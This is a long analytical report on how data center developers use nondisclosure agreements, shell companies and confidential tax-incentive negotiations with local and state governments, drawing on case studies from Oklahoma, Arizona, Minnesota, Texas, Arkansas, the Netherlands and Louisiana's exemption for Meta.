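
Some lawyers think the agreements are unenforceable. Reginald Armor, an assistant district attorney in Wagoner County, Oklahoma, reviewed the form that Coweta's officials signed and found that it was designed for private companies. It required disputes to go to Delaware, and he called its ban on admitting that talks existed "overbroad and problematic". Armor later wrote a memo concluding that state law bars public bodies from using private contracts to get around transparency rules, and that commissioners cannot bind a county by signing individually. No county official signed after that. Jeremy Telman, who teaches contract law at Oklahoma City University, told The Frontier that some of the agreements contained no means of enforcement, and that officials who spoke in the public interest would have a strong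 First Amendment defense. Governments in North Carolina have also responded to claims that they misused trade secrets by invoking sovereign immunity, which protects a state from lawsuits it has not agreed to.

These objections are strongest against blanket agreements. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Tucson Spotlight in *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits* that competent adults can generally make contracts about almost anything that is not illegal or clearly against public policy. A narrow promise to protect a real trade secret would probably be defensible despite Armor's criticisms.

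Officials tend to obey even a doubtful NDA, because testing it could cost them money. Craig High, a township supervisor in Pennsylvania, refused to sign one with Talen Energy. He told Huangpu (*Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*) that a signer can "get sued on either side", by the company for talking or by the public for withholding. In Pima County, the administrator mistakenly released Amazon's name to a reporter in July 2025. The county attorney's office told Heinz, a county supervisor, that the release exposed the county to liability under a second NDA, signed with IPI in June 2024. Another supervisor, Jennifer Allen, opposed the project but said she was trying to respect a "legally binding document". Tucson's city manager, Tim Thomure, abided by the agreements although he had signed nothing. The Arizona Daily Star reported no claim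 for damages over the release when it returned to the subject that autumn.

Larry Padora, who chairs the Schuylkill County commissioners in Pennsylvania, signed an NDA after the county's lawyer advised that it was "pointless" because records law would make it public. Padora thought the agreement was worthless and says it did not change how he dealt with constituents. But he did not disclose the only confidential thing he learned, that Amazon would use the data center, until it had been announced.

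### How often officials sign

The best count comes from Virginia, where sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Records requests produce the contracts themselves, so the result does not depend on officials' memories or candor. Michigan Public reported the figure as 25 of 31 projects, which would be a different finding, because a locality with one NDA may have approved other data centers without one.

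The figure could be too high or too low, as an earlier stage of the research around Fredericksburg shows. Uphaus reported that the students received a 2018 Amazon agreement for a project that apparently never happened, and that some of Amazon's other agreements may have concerned distribution centers rather than data centers. Including these would make the count too high. One county was largely unresponsive, and missing replies would make the count too low. The agreements' terms are broad. Senator Blumenthal's office, which is investigating the practice, notes that the Virginia agreements often limit disclosure of even the number and size of the planned data centers.

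The *Star Tribune* asked every Minnesota city with a known data center proposal in 2025 whether anyone in its government had signed an NDA. Someone had in eight of the twelve cities. Two counties, a school district and at least one state agency had also signed NDAs. The count relies on officials' answers and leaves out projects that were still secret, which are the ones most likely to have an NDA.

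The investigations in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma found examples of NDAs but don't show how common they are, because neither reported how many places with data center proposals had no NDA. Huangpu used records requests to find at least eight NDAs in Pennsylvania, with signers including township supervisors, county commissioners and a state cabinet secretary. The Frontier named six Oklahoma cities where officials had signed. Among the four whose terms it published, the time from the first signature to the public announcement ranged from one month in Sand Springs to almost two years in Claremore. In Coweta it was 17 months.

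By these figures, NDAs are normal practice for data centers, at least in Virginia and Minnesota. The figures do not measure how much more the public would have known without NDAs. Hermantown, Minnesota, gives every developer the same confidentiality whether or not anyone signs an NDA, according to its economic development director. Sand Springs annexed 827 acres of ranch land in June 2025 without telling residents that it might become a data center, four months before the city manager signed an NDA with Google. The city manager says that at the time of the annexation the city had heard only that a developer hoped to attract a data center. None of the studies compared data centers with other industries, so they cannot test the claim by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, that restaurants and large retailers use NDAs in the same way.

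### Testing the developers' reasons

Developers want NDAs because they fear rivals and rising land prices, which is also why they approach agencies before councils. Cuccaro and Mulligan add that a competitor could use up the utility's spare capacity as well as take the site. Both reasons are sound until the company has an option on the land and an agreement with the utility. After that, the land price is fixed and there is little left for a rival to take.

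The argument from land prices also assumes a private seller. In Pima County the seller was the county, and any landowner would want to know that Amazon might be the eventual user before agreeing on a price. *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), from the Uptime Institute, a research body that serves the data center industry, acknowledges that NDAs and shell companies can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another. When the other party is a government, taxpayers pay for the better deal.

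Companies do not always leave when officials refuse to sign NDAs. Chaska, Minnesota, has an informal policy against NDAs and declined one from the developer CloudHQ, which kept talking to the city and now has preliminary approval. But officials who refuse can get less information. The administrator of Pine Island, Minnesota, said its developer could not discuss the end user without an NDA, and Craig High never got his meeting with Talen Energy. In July 2025 the treasurer of the Southern Arizona Chamber warned that Project Blue's operator would "walk" if anyone named it before the approvals were complete. AWS was named within weeks, and the developer, Beale, carried on. This does not fully disprove the warning, because AWS said it had no commitment to the project.

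Applied Digital's chief executive gave the risk of insider trading as his main reason for the agreements. This is a good reason for a small listed company, because one campus is a large part of its business and news of it could move the share price. It is a weaker reason for Amazon, and the risk ends once the project is announced. A written promise not to trade on the information would address much of the concern and still let officials talk about water.

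Of the reasons for an NDA, only protecting trade secrets could last for years. Under North Carolina law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and an NDA is evidence of such efforts. A company may therefore want an NDA to preserve a legal claim, not to keep information from voters. But some companies claim that their water and electricity use is a trade secret. Redfern and Byrne write that this information can be crucial to a company's competitive standing. Super defends this legal position and regards water and energy as factors of production "not different in any kind" from a soft drink's secret formula, unless the amount used would break environmental law.

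A Virginia court has considered whether a data center's water use can be kept secret. Google paid $14 million for 312 acres in Botetourt County, and in September 2025 the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply the site. When Henri Gendreau, founder of a local news site, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the quantities. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government said that Google, more than the authority, believed the figures were proprietary. Gendreau sued, and on November 5 Judge Leisa Ciaffone ordered the authority to release the full contracts, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret*. An appeals court twice declined to hear requests to pause the order, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*. The released figure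 was 2 to 8 million gallons a day, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). An appeal was still pending in June 2026.

By the time of the lawsuit, Google owned the land and the project was public, so it no longer needed secrecy to hide the project from rivals or keep land prices down. The authority's director, Mike McEvoy, told WVTF that this was its first NDA to continue after a project was announced. Under Culpepper's account of quiet politics, a company that benefits from public inattention will spend money to delay disclosure, and Google did go to court over one number. Google may also have sincerely believed that rivals could work out the center's capacity from its water use.

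Super's comparison with a soft drink fails for a different reason. Nobody else depends on the drink's formula, but a data center's neighbors share its water supply, and the water authority has to decide whether there is enough. Decisions of that kind depend on total water use and peak electricity demand. Some developers publish these figures anyway, as Oppidan has done with estimates for its Minnesota projects, and Tucson released Project Blue's in July 2025. A trade secret claim is more plausible for the design of the cooling system or a detailed record of how the center's power use varies, which officials rarely need to publish.

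The other reasons can justify hiding a company's name while it compares sites and buys land, but not hiding it from a board that is about to vote. Heinz, who supported Project Blue, said that NDAs "cannot continue through the government approval process". Kenny Havard, who brought a data center to West Feliciana Parish without NDAs, would allow them only for proprietary information and would keep land sales and tax incentives public. State governments create some of the pressure for secrecy. In North Carolina, a company that announces its location before the state awards its incentives can be disqualified from receiving them.

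### What officials lose

Officials who cannot name the company, or admit that there is one, have trouble asking other places about it. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, met Project Blue's representatives in 2023 to promote the city. She told Arizona Luminaria that she did not know then that the project was a data center or that Amazon would run it. She thought that city and county staff could have passed on "the lessons learned from Valley cities" (those around Phoenix). Bonds argues that due diligence includes checking how a company has behaved elsewhere, which officials cannot do without its name. Tucson council member Rocque Perez had not signed a nondisclosure agreement, but he said that not knowing the end user limited what he could confidently consider.

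NDAs can also limit officials' access to outside experts. A rural county with few staff needs a hydrologist or an electricity consultant more than a large city does. The Coweta agreement required these experts to sign an NDA before seeing the information. The September 2025 agreement signed by Coweta's mayor and vice-mayor had the same requirement, and also covered "any other facts" about the project. The North Carolina clauses let a government consult experts who need the information, as long as they keep it confidential. This places little burden on the company, so a developer's refusal to accept it would be useful information for the county.

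Officials bound by an NDA also can't ask their constituents about a project. Nikki Lee, the council member whose ward would have included Project Blue, saw a draft development agreement in May 2025 and could not discuss it publicly until July. In Coweta, the council annexed part of the site five days after the mayor and vice-mayor signed NDAs, and nobody at the meeting mentioned a data center. Residents sometimes know things that the city needs to know. In Sand Springs, a conservation group called Land Legacy holds an easement on the land that the city annexed, and it has sued, alleging that nobody notified it beforehand. That annexation came before the city's NDA, so the NDA did not cause the city's silence.

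Some signers have come to regret their NDAs. Annie Harala, who chairs the board of St. Louis County, Minnesota, signed one to learn more about the Hermantown project, which she hoped would bring growth to the region. She now says that NDAs pit counties against each other and that she would probably not sign another. Beale, which used NDAs in Arizona and Oklahoma, told The Frontier that they can inhibit the communication it wants with communities, "especially as we seek community feedback". By then Beale had dropped the Coweta project, after residents packed the hearings and the planning commission voted against the project.

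## Shell companies, code names and intermediaries

An NDA bars officials who know a company's name from revealing it. A company that negotiates through a shell company can also keep its name from most officials and from anyone who reads the council's papers. NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies, as Quartz reports.

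### How a front company works

In Delaware or Nevada, a person can form a limited liability company, or LLC, without disclosing who owns or directs it. The public record shows the LLC's name and its registered agent, a firm that accepts legal mail for many companies. An employee of that firm, or a manager with no visible tie to the owner, can sign the papers. When the LLC does business in another state, it must register there too, and that filing sometimes includes an address or a manager's name that leads back to the owner.

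One site often has several shell companies. In Beaver Dam, one Meta shell signed the NDAs and another made the agreement with the city. In Rosemount, Minnesota, Jimnist LLC bought the land, Amber Kestral LLC took the electricity contract, and people writing from "Bigfoot Development Services" dealt with local officials. Someone who finds one name in a land record will not find it in the utility's filings. The council's papers use a code name, such as Project Bigfoot, instead of the company names.

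Companies also have ordinary reasons to put each large property in its own subsidiary, mainly to contain debts and lawsuits. Meta kept its subsidiary Amber Kestral on the power contract after Meta's own name was public. A subsidiary hides the company behind it only while nobody will say who owns it. In March 2025 the US Treasury dropped a rule that would have made American companies report their real owners to the federal government. Residents lost little by this, because the register was never going to be open to the public, though Quartz counts it as the loss of the main federal tool for identifying who is behind an LLC.

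### Google in Midlothian

Technology companies used shell companies and secrecy agreements well before the AI boom. The Washington Post's 2019 article *Google reaped millions in tax breaks* drew on records, some dating back to 2006, that an advocacy group had obtained from local governments. Google had used shell companies in five of the six data center localities that answered the group's requests. Lenoir, North Carolina, where Google's subsidiary was called Tapaha Dynamics, agreed to treat the project's number of workers, investment size, energy use and water use as trade secrets. The city attorney also instructed council members not to answer questions about the project at a public hearing.

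Google's representatives approached Midlothian, a Texas city near Dallas, in 2016 under a code name that matched neither of the subsidiaries they set up for the project. They asked officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before saying whom they represented, and told them about a year later that it was Google. One of the subsidiaries, Sharka, registered with the state in early 2018. That May, officials approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for the data center on the first day they discussed it publicly. The city publicly named Google two months later, and Sharka changed its main address to Google's headquarters.

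Larry Barnett, who led one of the agencies that negotiated the deal, said cities win projects by following the company's lead. He thought residents had done well from the $500 million development, which promised 40 jobs. After the local newspaper named Google as the company, many residents objected to the tax breaks and the small number of jobs, but officials had already approved the deal.

### Project Bigfoot in Rosemount

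Rosemount, a suburb of St. Paul, rezoned land for Meta without telling the public who wanted it or what for. In *How Meta wanted*, Kaszuba reconstructs the negotiations from documents obtained by Public Record Media, a nonprofit that sues for access to government records. In June 2021 a Meta representative sent a draft of the city's NDA to a manager at the utility, Xcel Energy, and asked Xcel to have the city review it. In July 2022 the city signed an NDA with Jimnist that covered the existence of the project and "the entity/company behind the project". Kaszuba argues that Minnesota's records law does not let a government withhold a company's identity as a trade secret. Rosemount negotiated the term down from the five years Meta wanted to two and kept its duty to answer records requests.

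The planning commission's hearing in December 2022 lasted six minutes. The only speaker was the company's consultant, from the engineering firm Kimley-Horn, who said the applicant's identity was still confidential. City staff had already sent the commission's chair talking points about a Fortune 500 company and a "high-tech campus". One commissioner asked whether the University of Minnesota, which owned the land, would be using the project. Another questioned how much flexibility the plan gave an unnamed developer. The commission approved the plan unanimously. The city then approved the development plan and the rezoning without publicly saying that the project was a data center, according to the Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025).

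A month before that hearing, Xcel had told the state utility commission in a filing that the project was a data center for the company's own operations, as the Star Tribune reported the following year. The city was therefore keeping from its residents something Xcel had already told the commission.

Meta's name came out in September 2023, in another filing with the utility commission and in the university's papers for the land sale. Dozens of residents objected when the planning commission took up the final site plan that autumn, but the commission again approved it unanimously. The objections may have had some effect, because a Kimley-Horn consultant wrote to city officials that a few commissioners had almost been swayed, and asked whether the project's backers needed to "sell" it more. But the city had already rezoned the land from agriculture to business park. Meta asked for the secrecy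 and its consultant kept the project on schedule, while city and university officials went along willingly. Kaszuba's documents show that residents had no chance to argue about the rezoning while knowing what it was for, though not that Rosemount got worse terms because of the secrecy.

### Three companies in Arkansas

In Arkansas, three companies with no public tie to Google each dealt with a different city. Willowbend Capital LLC signed a memorandum with Little Rock and bought about 380 acres at the city's port for about $23 million, according to White River Now. Forgelight Ventures LLC dealt with Conway, and Groot LLC with West Memphis, whose council approved a $10 billion agreement to accept payments in lieu of taxes. Arkansas Business found that state records listed Michael Montfort as manager of all three companies.

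Google confirmed the West Memphis project in September 2025, according to the Daily Memphian's *Google confirms West Memphis data center*. In April 2026, it confirmed buying land at the port, according to its project page, *Hello, Little Rock!*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, cited by Quartz, has also tied the Conway project to Google. Because all three projects used the same manager, anyone who identified one owner could guess the others. West Memphis's NDA also required the city to claim every available exemption from the state's records law.

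### Approval before there is an end user

A speculative developer seeks approvals before it has an end user, so it can go through a hearing without naming one and without hiding anything. It gains control of the land, has a city annex or rezone it, lines up electricity and then offers the site to technology companies. If the council asks who will run the servers, the developer can truthfully answer that nobody has committed.

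The city of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, says that the landowners requested the June 2025 annexation and that it had no legal duty to notify the neighbors. Kyle Schmidt, who lives about a mile from the site, learned of the annexation the next day, The Frontier reported. Annexing the land lets the city collect a 2 percent fee on the site's electricity use, which it expects to bring in $100 million over 25 years. The city's interest in that revenue explains the annexation at least as well as any company's influence does.

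The developer, White Rose Partners, named Google as the likely end user in January 2026 (Jackson, 2026). In February the council voted 6 to 1 to rezone the land (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). The council knew about Google by then, but the city's earlier annexation of the land had given the council authority over the zoning. Many of the closest neighbors live outside the city and cannot vote for its council.

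A court could still undo the annexation. Schmidt's group has sued, and *Drummond seeks to join Sand Springs data center annexation fight* (Allen, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, asked to join the case in October 2026. The dispute is partly about a narrow strip of land that Sand Springs annexed in 1966 and used to connect the site to the city. Oklahoma law prohibits a city from using such a strip solely to reach territory it wants to annex. Sand Springs replies that the strip also kept neighboring towns from encroaching on the city, and that it is too late to challenge it. The court is scheduled to hear the city's motion to dismiss on December 22.

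### What an unknown name prevents

With Google's name, Sand Springs could easily have checked the company's record. Google opened a data center in Mayes County, also in northeastern Oklahoma, in 2011, and officials there could have described its noise, its water use and the taxes it actually paid. This kind of check was not possible for a project that did not yet have an end user.

Officials also need to know who owns a shell company to check for conflicts of interest. A council member should abstain when a vote would benefit an employer, a client or a company in which the member's family owns shares. A member who doesn't know who owns Jimnist can't tell whether to abstain, and if the member knows but the public doesn't, nobody else can check that decision. Neither Kaszuba nor the Washington Post reported such a conflict, but the secrecy would have hidden one.

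Residents also cannot tell which AI company will run the site, or even whether it is for AI. The campus that Rosemount approved as a business park began operating in June 2026 with AI chips and an estimated 178 megawatts of computing power, all used by Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Rosemount*. Hatchbo LLC has signed a ten-year agreement to rent 500 megawatts of power equipment for data centers. A securities filing describes Hatchbo only as an affiliate of a global technology company that is a leader in AI computing. A state that wanted to question the technology company about its AI systems would not know whom to contact.

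### How names come out

Developers find it hardest to stay anonymous when they buy electricity, at least where a state commission reviews the contract. In December 2025, officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, still would not say who was behind the city's data center. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission now lists power contracts for Harmony Group LLC in Hermantown and Echo Zone LLC in Pine Island, and identifies both companies as Google subsidiaries. The commission can still keep the expected load and detailed rates secret. Environmental permits tend to reveal the building but not its owner. Groot applied to the US Army Corps of Engineers for a permit for a data center site nine months before Google confirmed its involvement.

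Mistakes in corporate filings sometimes reveal who owns a shell company. Piqua, Ohio, approved a tax abatement for J5 LLC before residents knew who owned it. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* found that J5's Nevada branch had listed a building at Meta's headquarters as its address. The same filing named a manager who was listed as a senior Facebook lawyer in a 2021 securities filing. (Hunterbrook has an investment affiliate, which said it held no related positions.) This is strong evidence that Meta is behind J5, although Meta did not comment.

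Hunterbrook also used a weaker method, searching for companies that listed the same officer as J5. That officer is an employee of a Delaware firm that forms companies for clients. Of the 78 companies Hunterbrook found, six had links to data centers, and four of those were confirmed Meta companies, including Laidley LLC in Louisiana. Hatchbo was also among the six, but nobody has confirmed that it belongs to Meta.

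The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat* reports that residents of Calvert County, Maryland, learned of Amazon's interest in March 2026, when the company advertised for a senior data center construction manager there. No company had applied to build a data center in the county. County officials replied that any company that decides to build must go through public review, and Amazon said it had signed no NDA with the county. But in December 2025, a commissioner who had signed agreements with two other data center developers told a state legislator that the county's NDA was not with a data center.

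### Whether anonymity keeps land prices down

The main defense of shell companies is that sellers raise their prices when they know who is buying. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company used dummy corporations to buy 27,443 acres in central Florida from 51 owners, at an average of $182 an acre. Land prices in the area rose more than 1,000 percent after Disney's name came out, Quartz reports. When a buyer needs dozens of owners to sell, the last one can hold out for almost any price.

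The evidence on data centers is less persuasive. Quartz cites farmland in central Ohio that once cost $30,000 an acre and now costs more than $150,000 when rezoned for data centers. Most of that increase presumably comes from the rezoning, whoever the buyer is. Even when a shell company hides the buyer's name, the seller can sometimes guess that the buyer is rich. In Mason County, Kentucky, three men who would not name their backer offered a doctor $10 million for a 250-acre farm, 35 times what the owner had paid in 1988.

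The defense of secrecy doesn't fit Rosemount well because the university was the only seller, and its staff knew they were dealing with Meta before the sale went to the university's governing board. A university official exchanged emails with a Meta representative called "Ken Confidential", which the university knew was an alias. The 280 acres sold for $39.7 million, or about $142,000 an acre. Rosemount's mayor gave a better reason for the secrecy, saying that Meta was comparing several sites when the city signed the NDA.

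In Council Bluffs, Iowa, Google bought 850 acres for one dollar from a nonprofit that works with the city. The price looks like a subsidy. The Washington Post suggested that secret negotiations had helped Google get favorable land prices, but a seller's not knowing who the buyer was would not explain a price of one dollar. The public has more reason to know about a subsidy than about an ordinary sale.

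Keeping land prices down no longer justifies using a shell company, or an NDA, once the developer has options on the land. Companies can reply that they often buy land five to ten years ahead and may want the neighboring farm later. But the neighbors already learn from a rezoning application that a data center may be coming, and that alone raises their asking prices. Microsoft gave up NDAs with local governments but kept them for private land purchases, a line close to the point where the land-price argument stops applying. It also bought its site in Becker, Minnesota, under its own name.

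### Meta in Zeewolde

The public in the Dutch town of Zeewolde learned of Meta's involvement before the zoning vote. In March 2019, Meta asked the national investment agency for a site, and late that year it approached the town, a minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The Commissie mer's advice on the project's environmental impact, *Bedrijventerrein Trekkersveld IV*, named only Polder Networks B.V. as the builder. The town also signed a secret letter of intent code-named "Tulip".

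Meta confirmed its role in late 2021, when Zeewolde's executive sent the zoning plan to the town council, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. The council approved it that December by 11 votes to 8 (Dutch News, *Small Dutch town Zeewolde backs massive Facebook data centre*, 2021). Three months later, a party that opposed the data center won 10 of the 19 council seats. Its leader warned that the zoning change would be difficult to reverse (Dutch News, *Town council says no*, 2022).

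Meta paused the project that same month and later abandoned it. Local voters were one cause, and Meta's own lobbying was another. *Facebook's aggressive, uncompromising lobbying killed Zeewolde data center* (NL Times, 2022) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that Meta's lobbyist had annoyed national officials by insisting on preferential treatment. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, later annulled the zoning plan. The town has since announced in its official gazette (Gemeenteblad, 2024) that it no longer had a reason to keep the Tulip papers secret.

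## Tax breaks negotiated between competing places

A developer that hides its name usually also hides where else it could build, so officials have to decide how large a tax break to offer without knowing whether they need to offer one at all.

### The four subsidies

The most valuable subsidy is usually an exemption from sales tax on equipment such as servers. That tax is close to 10 percent in Louisiana. A property tax abatement covers land and buildings and, in states that tax business equipment, the servers as well. A payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, has much the same effect. Usually, a public board takes legal ownership of the property, which removes it from the tax rolls, and leases it to the company for an agreed payment smaller than the tax. The fourth subsidy is cheap land, such as the 850 acres that Google bought for one dollar in Council Bluffs.

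The equipment exemption is worth so much because companies replace servers every few years. Suppose a data center has a $200 million building and $800 million of servers that its owner replaces every five years. Over twenty years, the owner buys four sets of servers for $3.2 billion. At a rate of 9.56 percent, the tax would be at most $19 million on the building materials and construction and $306 million on the servers. If the exemption covered only the first set of servers, it would be worth about $76 million. The Louisiana Legislature's *Exemptions; data center facility equipment* covers "refreshments, replacements, and upgrades" for twenty years, and the state's recruiting agency can add another ten.

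### A contest between two counties

A company compares places by the profit it expects in each before any subsidy, plus the subsidy each one offers. The smallest subsidy that will bring it to county A instead of county B is

smallest subsidy from A = (profit in B + subsidy from B) − profit in A

If the smallest subsidy needed to attract the company is zero or less, the company will come to County A anyway. The most A should offer is the taxes and wages the project would bring, minus the cost of serving it. If attracting the company would take more than that, A should let the project go.

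Suppose a data center would earn $900 million over twenty years in A, which has spare power, and $860 million in B, and B offers a tax break of $30 million. B is then worth $890 million to the company, so the company has already chosen A, and A could offer nothing. But officials in A don't know this. They know that the project is worth $120 million to their county and that the company's consultant has mentioned a strong rival. They guess that the subsidy they need is equally likely to be any amount up to $100 million. On that guess, an offer of *s* million dollars succeeds with probability *s*/100 and leaves the county with 120 − *s*, so the average gain in millions is

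(*s* / 100) × (120 − *s*)

This is largest when *s* is 60. County A offers $60 million, the company accepts, and the county has spent half the value of the project on a decision the company had already made. This happens without anyone in A being foolish or corrupt, because the company knew its profit in each county and had read both offers, while A knew only its own side.

Publishing the offers would help A, though it would not always make the project free. If the project is worth $70 million to B, and B can see A's bid, B may raise its own offer to $70 million. The company would then value B at $930 million, and A would have to pay $30 million, half of what it paid when it was guessing. A would also find out if a rival had never made an offer.

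Critics often cite Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters as the template for secret bidding. Amazon required every competing city and state to sign an NDA. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, told Type Investigations that offers reached the billions because no bidder knew what the others were doing. Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation, because open bidding can also push offers up, and New Jersey and Maryland announced two of the largest offers, of about $7 billion and more than $8 billion, while the contest was still running. Amazon instead chose New York and Arlington, Virginia, which had offered far less, and later dropped New York after local opposition. Arlington is just across the river from Maryland's Washington suburbs, so Amazon valued something else about Virginia more than the extra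 billions Maryland offered.

### How often a subsidy changes the decision

State and local governments have often paid for location decisions that companies had already made, as Miklian notes, citing the political scientist Nathan Jensen and the economists Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar. In *Bargaining and the Effectiveness of Economic Development Incentives* (2018), Jensen estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the projects in a Texas program that reduced school property taxes would have come to the state without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) and concluded that typical incentives change between 2 and 25 percent of the location decisions they are meant to influence. Slattery and Zidar, in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), found some job gains from attracting a company but no strong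 evidence of wider growth in the places that paid.

These estimates may be too low for data centers. They mostly cover factories and offices, where the subsidy is small compared with wages. Servers make up most of the cost of an AI data center, so a 9 or 10 percent tax on them could well decide between two otherwise equal sites. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 report by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), found that companies call the sales tax exemption an important factor in choosing a location, and that about 90 percent of the industry uses it. The companies benefit from the exemption and so have a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible given the sums involved.

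The argument for matching other states' exemptions is weaker for states as a group. When most states offer the same exemption, a state without one may drop out of contention, but the states that have one compete on the same terms as if none did, and they collect less tax. Each state can be right to match its neighbors even though they would all do better if none offered the exemption.

Officials have political reasons to overpay. Miklian cites research by Yang (2024) showing that attracting a corporate headquarters affects how voters judge the politicians in office. The announcement comes immediately, but the lost revenue is spread over decades and appears in the budgets of later governments.

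### How Louisiana came to exempt Meta

When Meta looked for a site in the South in early 2024, Louisiana had no sales tax break for data centers. Riegel (2025), in *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center*, reconstructed the negotiations from interviews with 12 participants. The electric utility Entergy Louisiana courted Meta first, inviting its staff to New Orleans that January. In early February, Meta's representatives met Governor Landry at his mansion, along with state House Speaker Phillip DeVillier and the acting head of the state's recruiting agency. Landry knew which company the visitors worked for, but DeVillier and the agency head did not.

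The visitors said they were interested in a site in Richland Parish that the state already owned and had certified for industry, but that the project could not go ahead without a sales tax exemption on servers and equipment. Susan Bourgeois, who became the agency's secretary, later summarized their message as "If you don't have this, we will not consider your state" (Lake 2026, *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*).

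Meta had reason to say this whether or not it was true. It already had a favorite site in Louisiana, which suggests that the state was ahead before anyone discussed tax. But Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas all had similar incentives. If Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on servers, avoiding Louisiana's 9.56 percent tax by building in a neighboring state might have outweighed the advantages of the site.

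Lawmakers could not take up tax exemptions in the 2024 regular session, but they could pass rebates, which refund a tax after the company has paid it. Chris Turner, a Republican representative, had a bill to rebate the sales tax on rural broadband equipment. Tan and Farrell report in *How Meta Got Everything It Wanted* that in April, Landry sent an urgent message telling Richard Nelson, the revenue secretary, to get the bill passed because they needed it for something else. DeVillier told Turner that he would have to "hijack" the bill but could not explain why. DeVillier and Nelson then rewrote it to cover data centers.

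Turner told the appropriations committee that Louisiana needed to do what its neighbors had done. Only one member, Beryl Amedee, seemed to notice the change. She asked why a broadband bill had turned into a tax break for AI data centers, and Nelson answered that it would make the state more competitive. The House passed the bill 83–4 on May 15 and the Senate 35–0 on May 23, according to LegiScan's *LA HB827* (2024). Landry signed it on June 19, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB827* (2024). Legislators turned the rebate into an exemption in a special session that November, which is why some news reports date the tax break to late 2024.

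Lawmakers had a warning about the cost. The Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note on HB 827* (2024), dated the day of the House vote, described an "unconstrained commitment of at least 20 years" that could cost the state tens of millions of dollars or more each year, and local governments a similar amount. Its only worked example was the smallest project that would qualify, a $200 million investment that would cost the state $8.9 million and local governments $10.2 million. The note also pointed out that companies could combine the rebate with other incentives, so it was unclear which one, "if any", would attract a project.

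Lawmakers did not know the company's name or the size of its plans. Turner eventually learned that it was Meta, but said he and others "couldn't answer a lot of questions" because of the NDA. Mckendry reported in *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their votes* (September 2026) that some of the Democrats who had supported the bill regretted it or would have examined it more closely. Their regret suggests that the secrecy mattered, although 83 members had voted for a bill whose cost the legislature's own staff could not estimate.

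### The parish's part

In July 2024, commissioners in Richland Parish approved tax breaks for Laidley LLC, Meta's Delaware subsidiary, which proposed a "multi-billion-dollar datacenter campus" under the code name Project Sucre. Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break* takes this account from an investigation by Jon Keegan of Sherwood News. The sales tax break came from the state legislature, though some summaries imply that the parish granted the whole $3.3 billion. Pixel Envy's *Meta Secured Over $3 Billion in Tax Breaks in Louisiana* quotes Keegan as writing that the parish committee approved "financing plans", which fits the property tax deal better than the sales tax break.

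That deal, a PILOT (payment in lieu of taxes), could exempt Meta from 60 percent of local property taxes if the company reaches 300 jobs, according to DeSmog's *In Louisiana, Data Center Hype Faces AI Regulation and Community Resistance* (2026). The Richland board that would normally have issued it was defunct, so Mike Busada, a Shreveport lawyer who helped negotiate for the state, asked the Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority to issue it instead, although Richland Parish is in the northeast.

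Meta also wanted to buy the state's 1,440 acres, but state law requires public bidding for such a sale. Busada arranged a long lease instead, with a promise that the state would work on changing the law. Moneywise reports that the rent is $732,000 a year, or roughly $500 an acre, with an option to buy the land for $12 million, or about $8,300 an acre. These may be fair prices for farmland that the state had failed to market for nearly two decades, but nobody can tell without bids.

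The state obtained job requirements in return for the PILOT, as well as the right to take back the land if Meta failed to invest enough. "We don't want to give them a dollar more than we have to," Busada said. The sales tax law makes that hard to achieve because its exemption has no dollar limit. The operator has to swear that it will create at least 50 jobs and intends to invest at least $200 million by mid-2029, and the exemption then grows with its purchases.

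The law applies to any data center that meets those conditions, including ones that would have come without it. Josh Fleig, an official at the recruiting agency, said in Business Report's *Meta's reported arrival is expected to invite a new era of investment* that the state had moved quickly to create the program to be competitive. By writing a general law, the state avoided favoring one company but gave up the chance to bargain over the tax with later arrivals such as Amazon.

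By Carpenter and Moss's test, there is good evidence that Meta wanted the law and acted to get it, but weaker evidence that the public lost by it, because some exemption was probably necessary to compete with the four other states that already had one. Louisiana may still have given more than it had to. Texas exempts data centers only from the state's sales tax, whereas Louisiana's law covers local sales taxes too. Each percentage point of sales tax on $35 billion of equipment is worth $350 million. The governor also wanted the project badly enough to rush the bill through, so Meta seems to have bargained from a strong position with an eager governor rather than steered a reluctant government.

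### What the exemption costs per job

The $3.3 billion estimate multiplies the roughly $35 billion that Sherwood News expects Meta to spend on the site's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by the combined sales tax rate of 9.56 percent. Angelo (2026), in *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*, reports that Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, considers the figure conservative. It leaves out cooling and electrical equipment, replacement chips and the property tax reduction. But Lake writes that Meta still pays a 1 percent local sales tax on its purchases, and if this applies to the GPUs, the estimate falls to about $3 billion.

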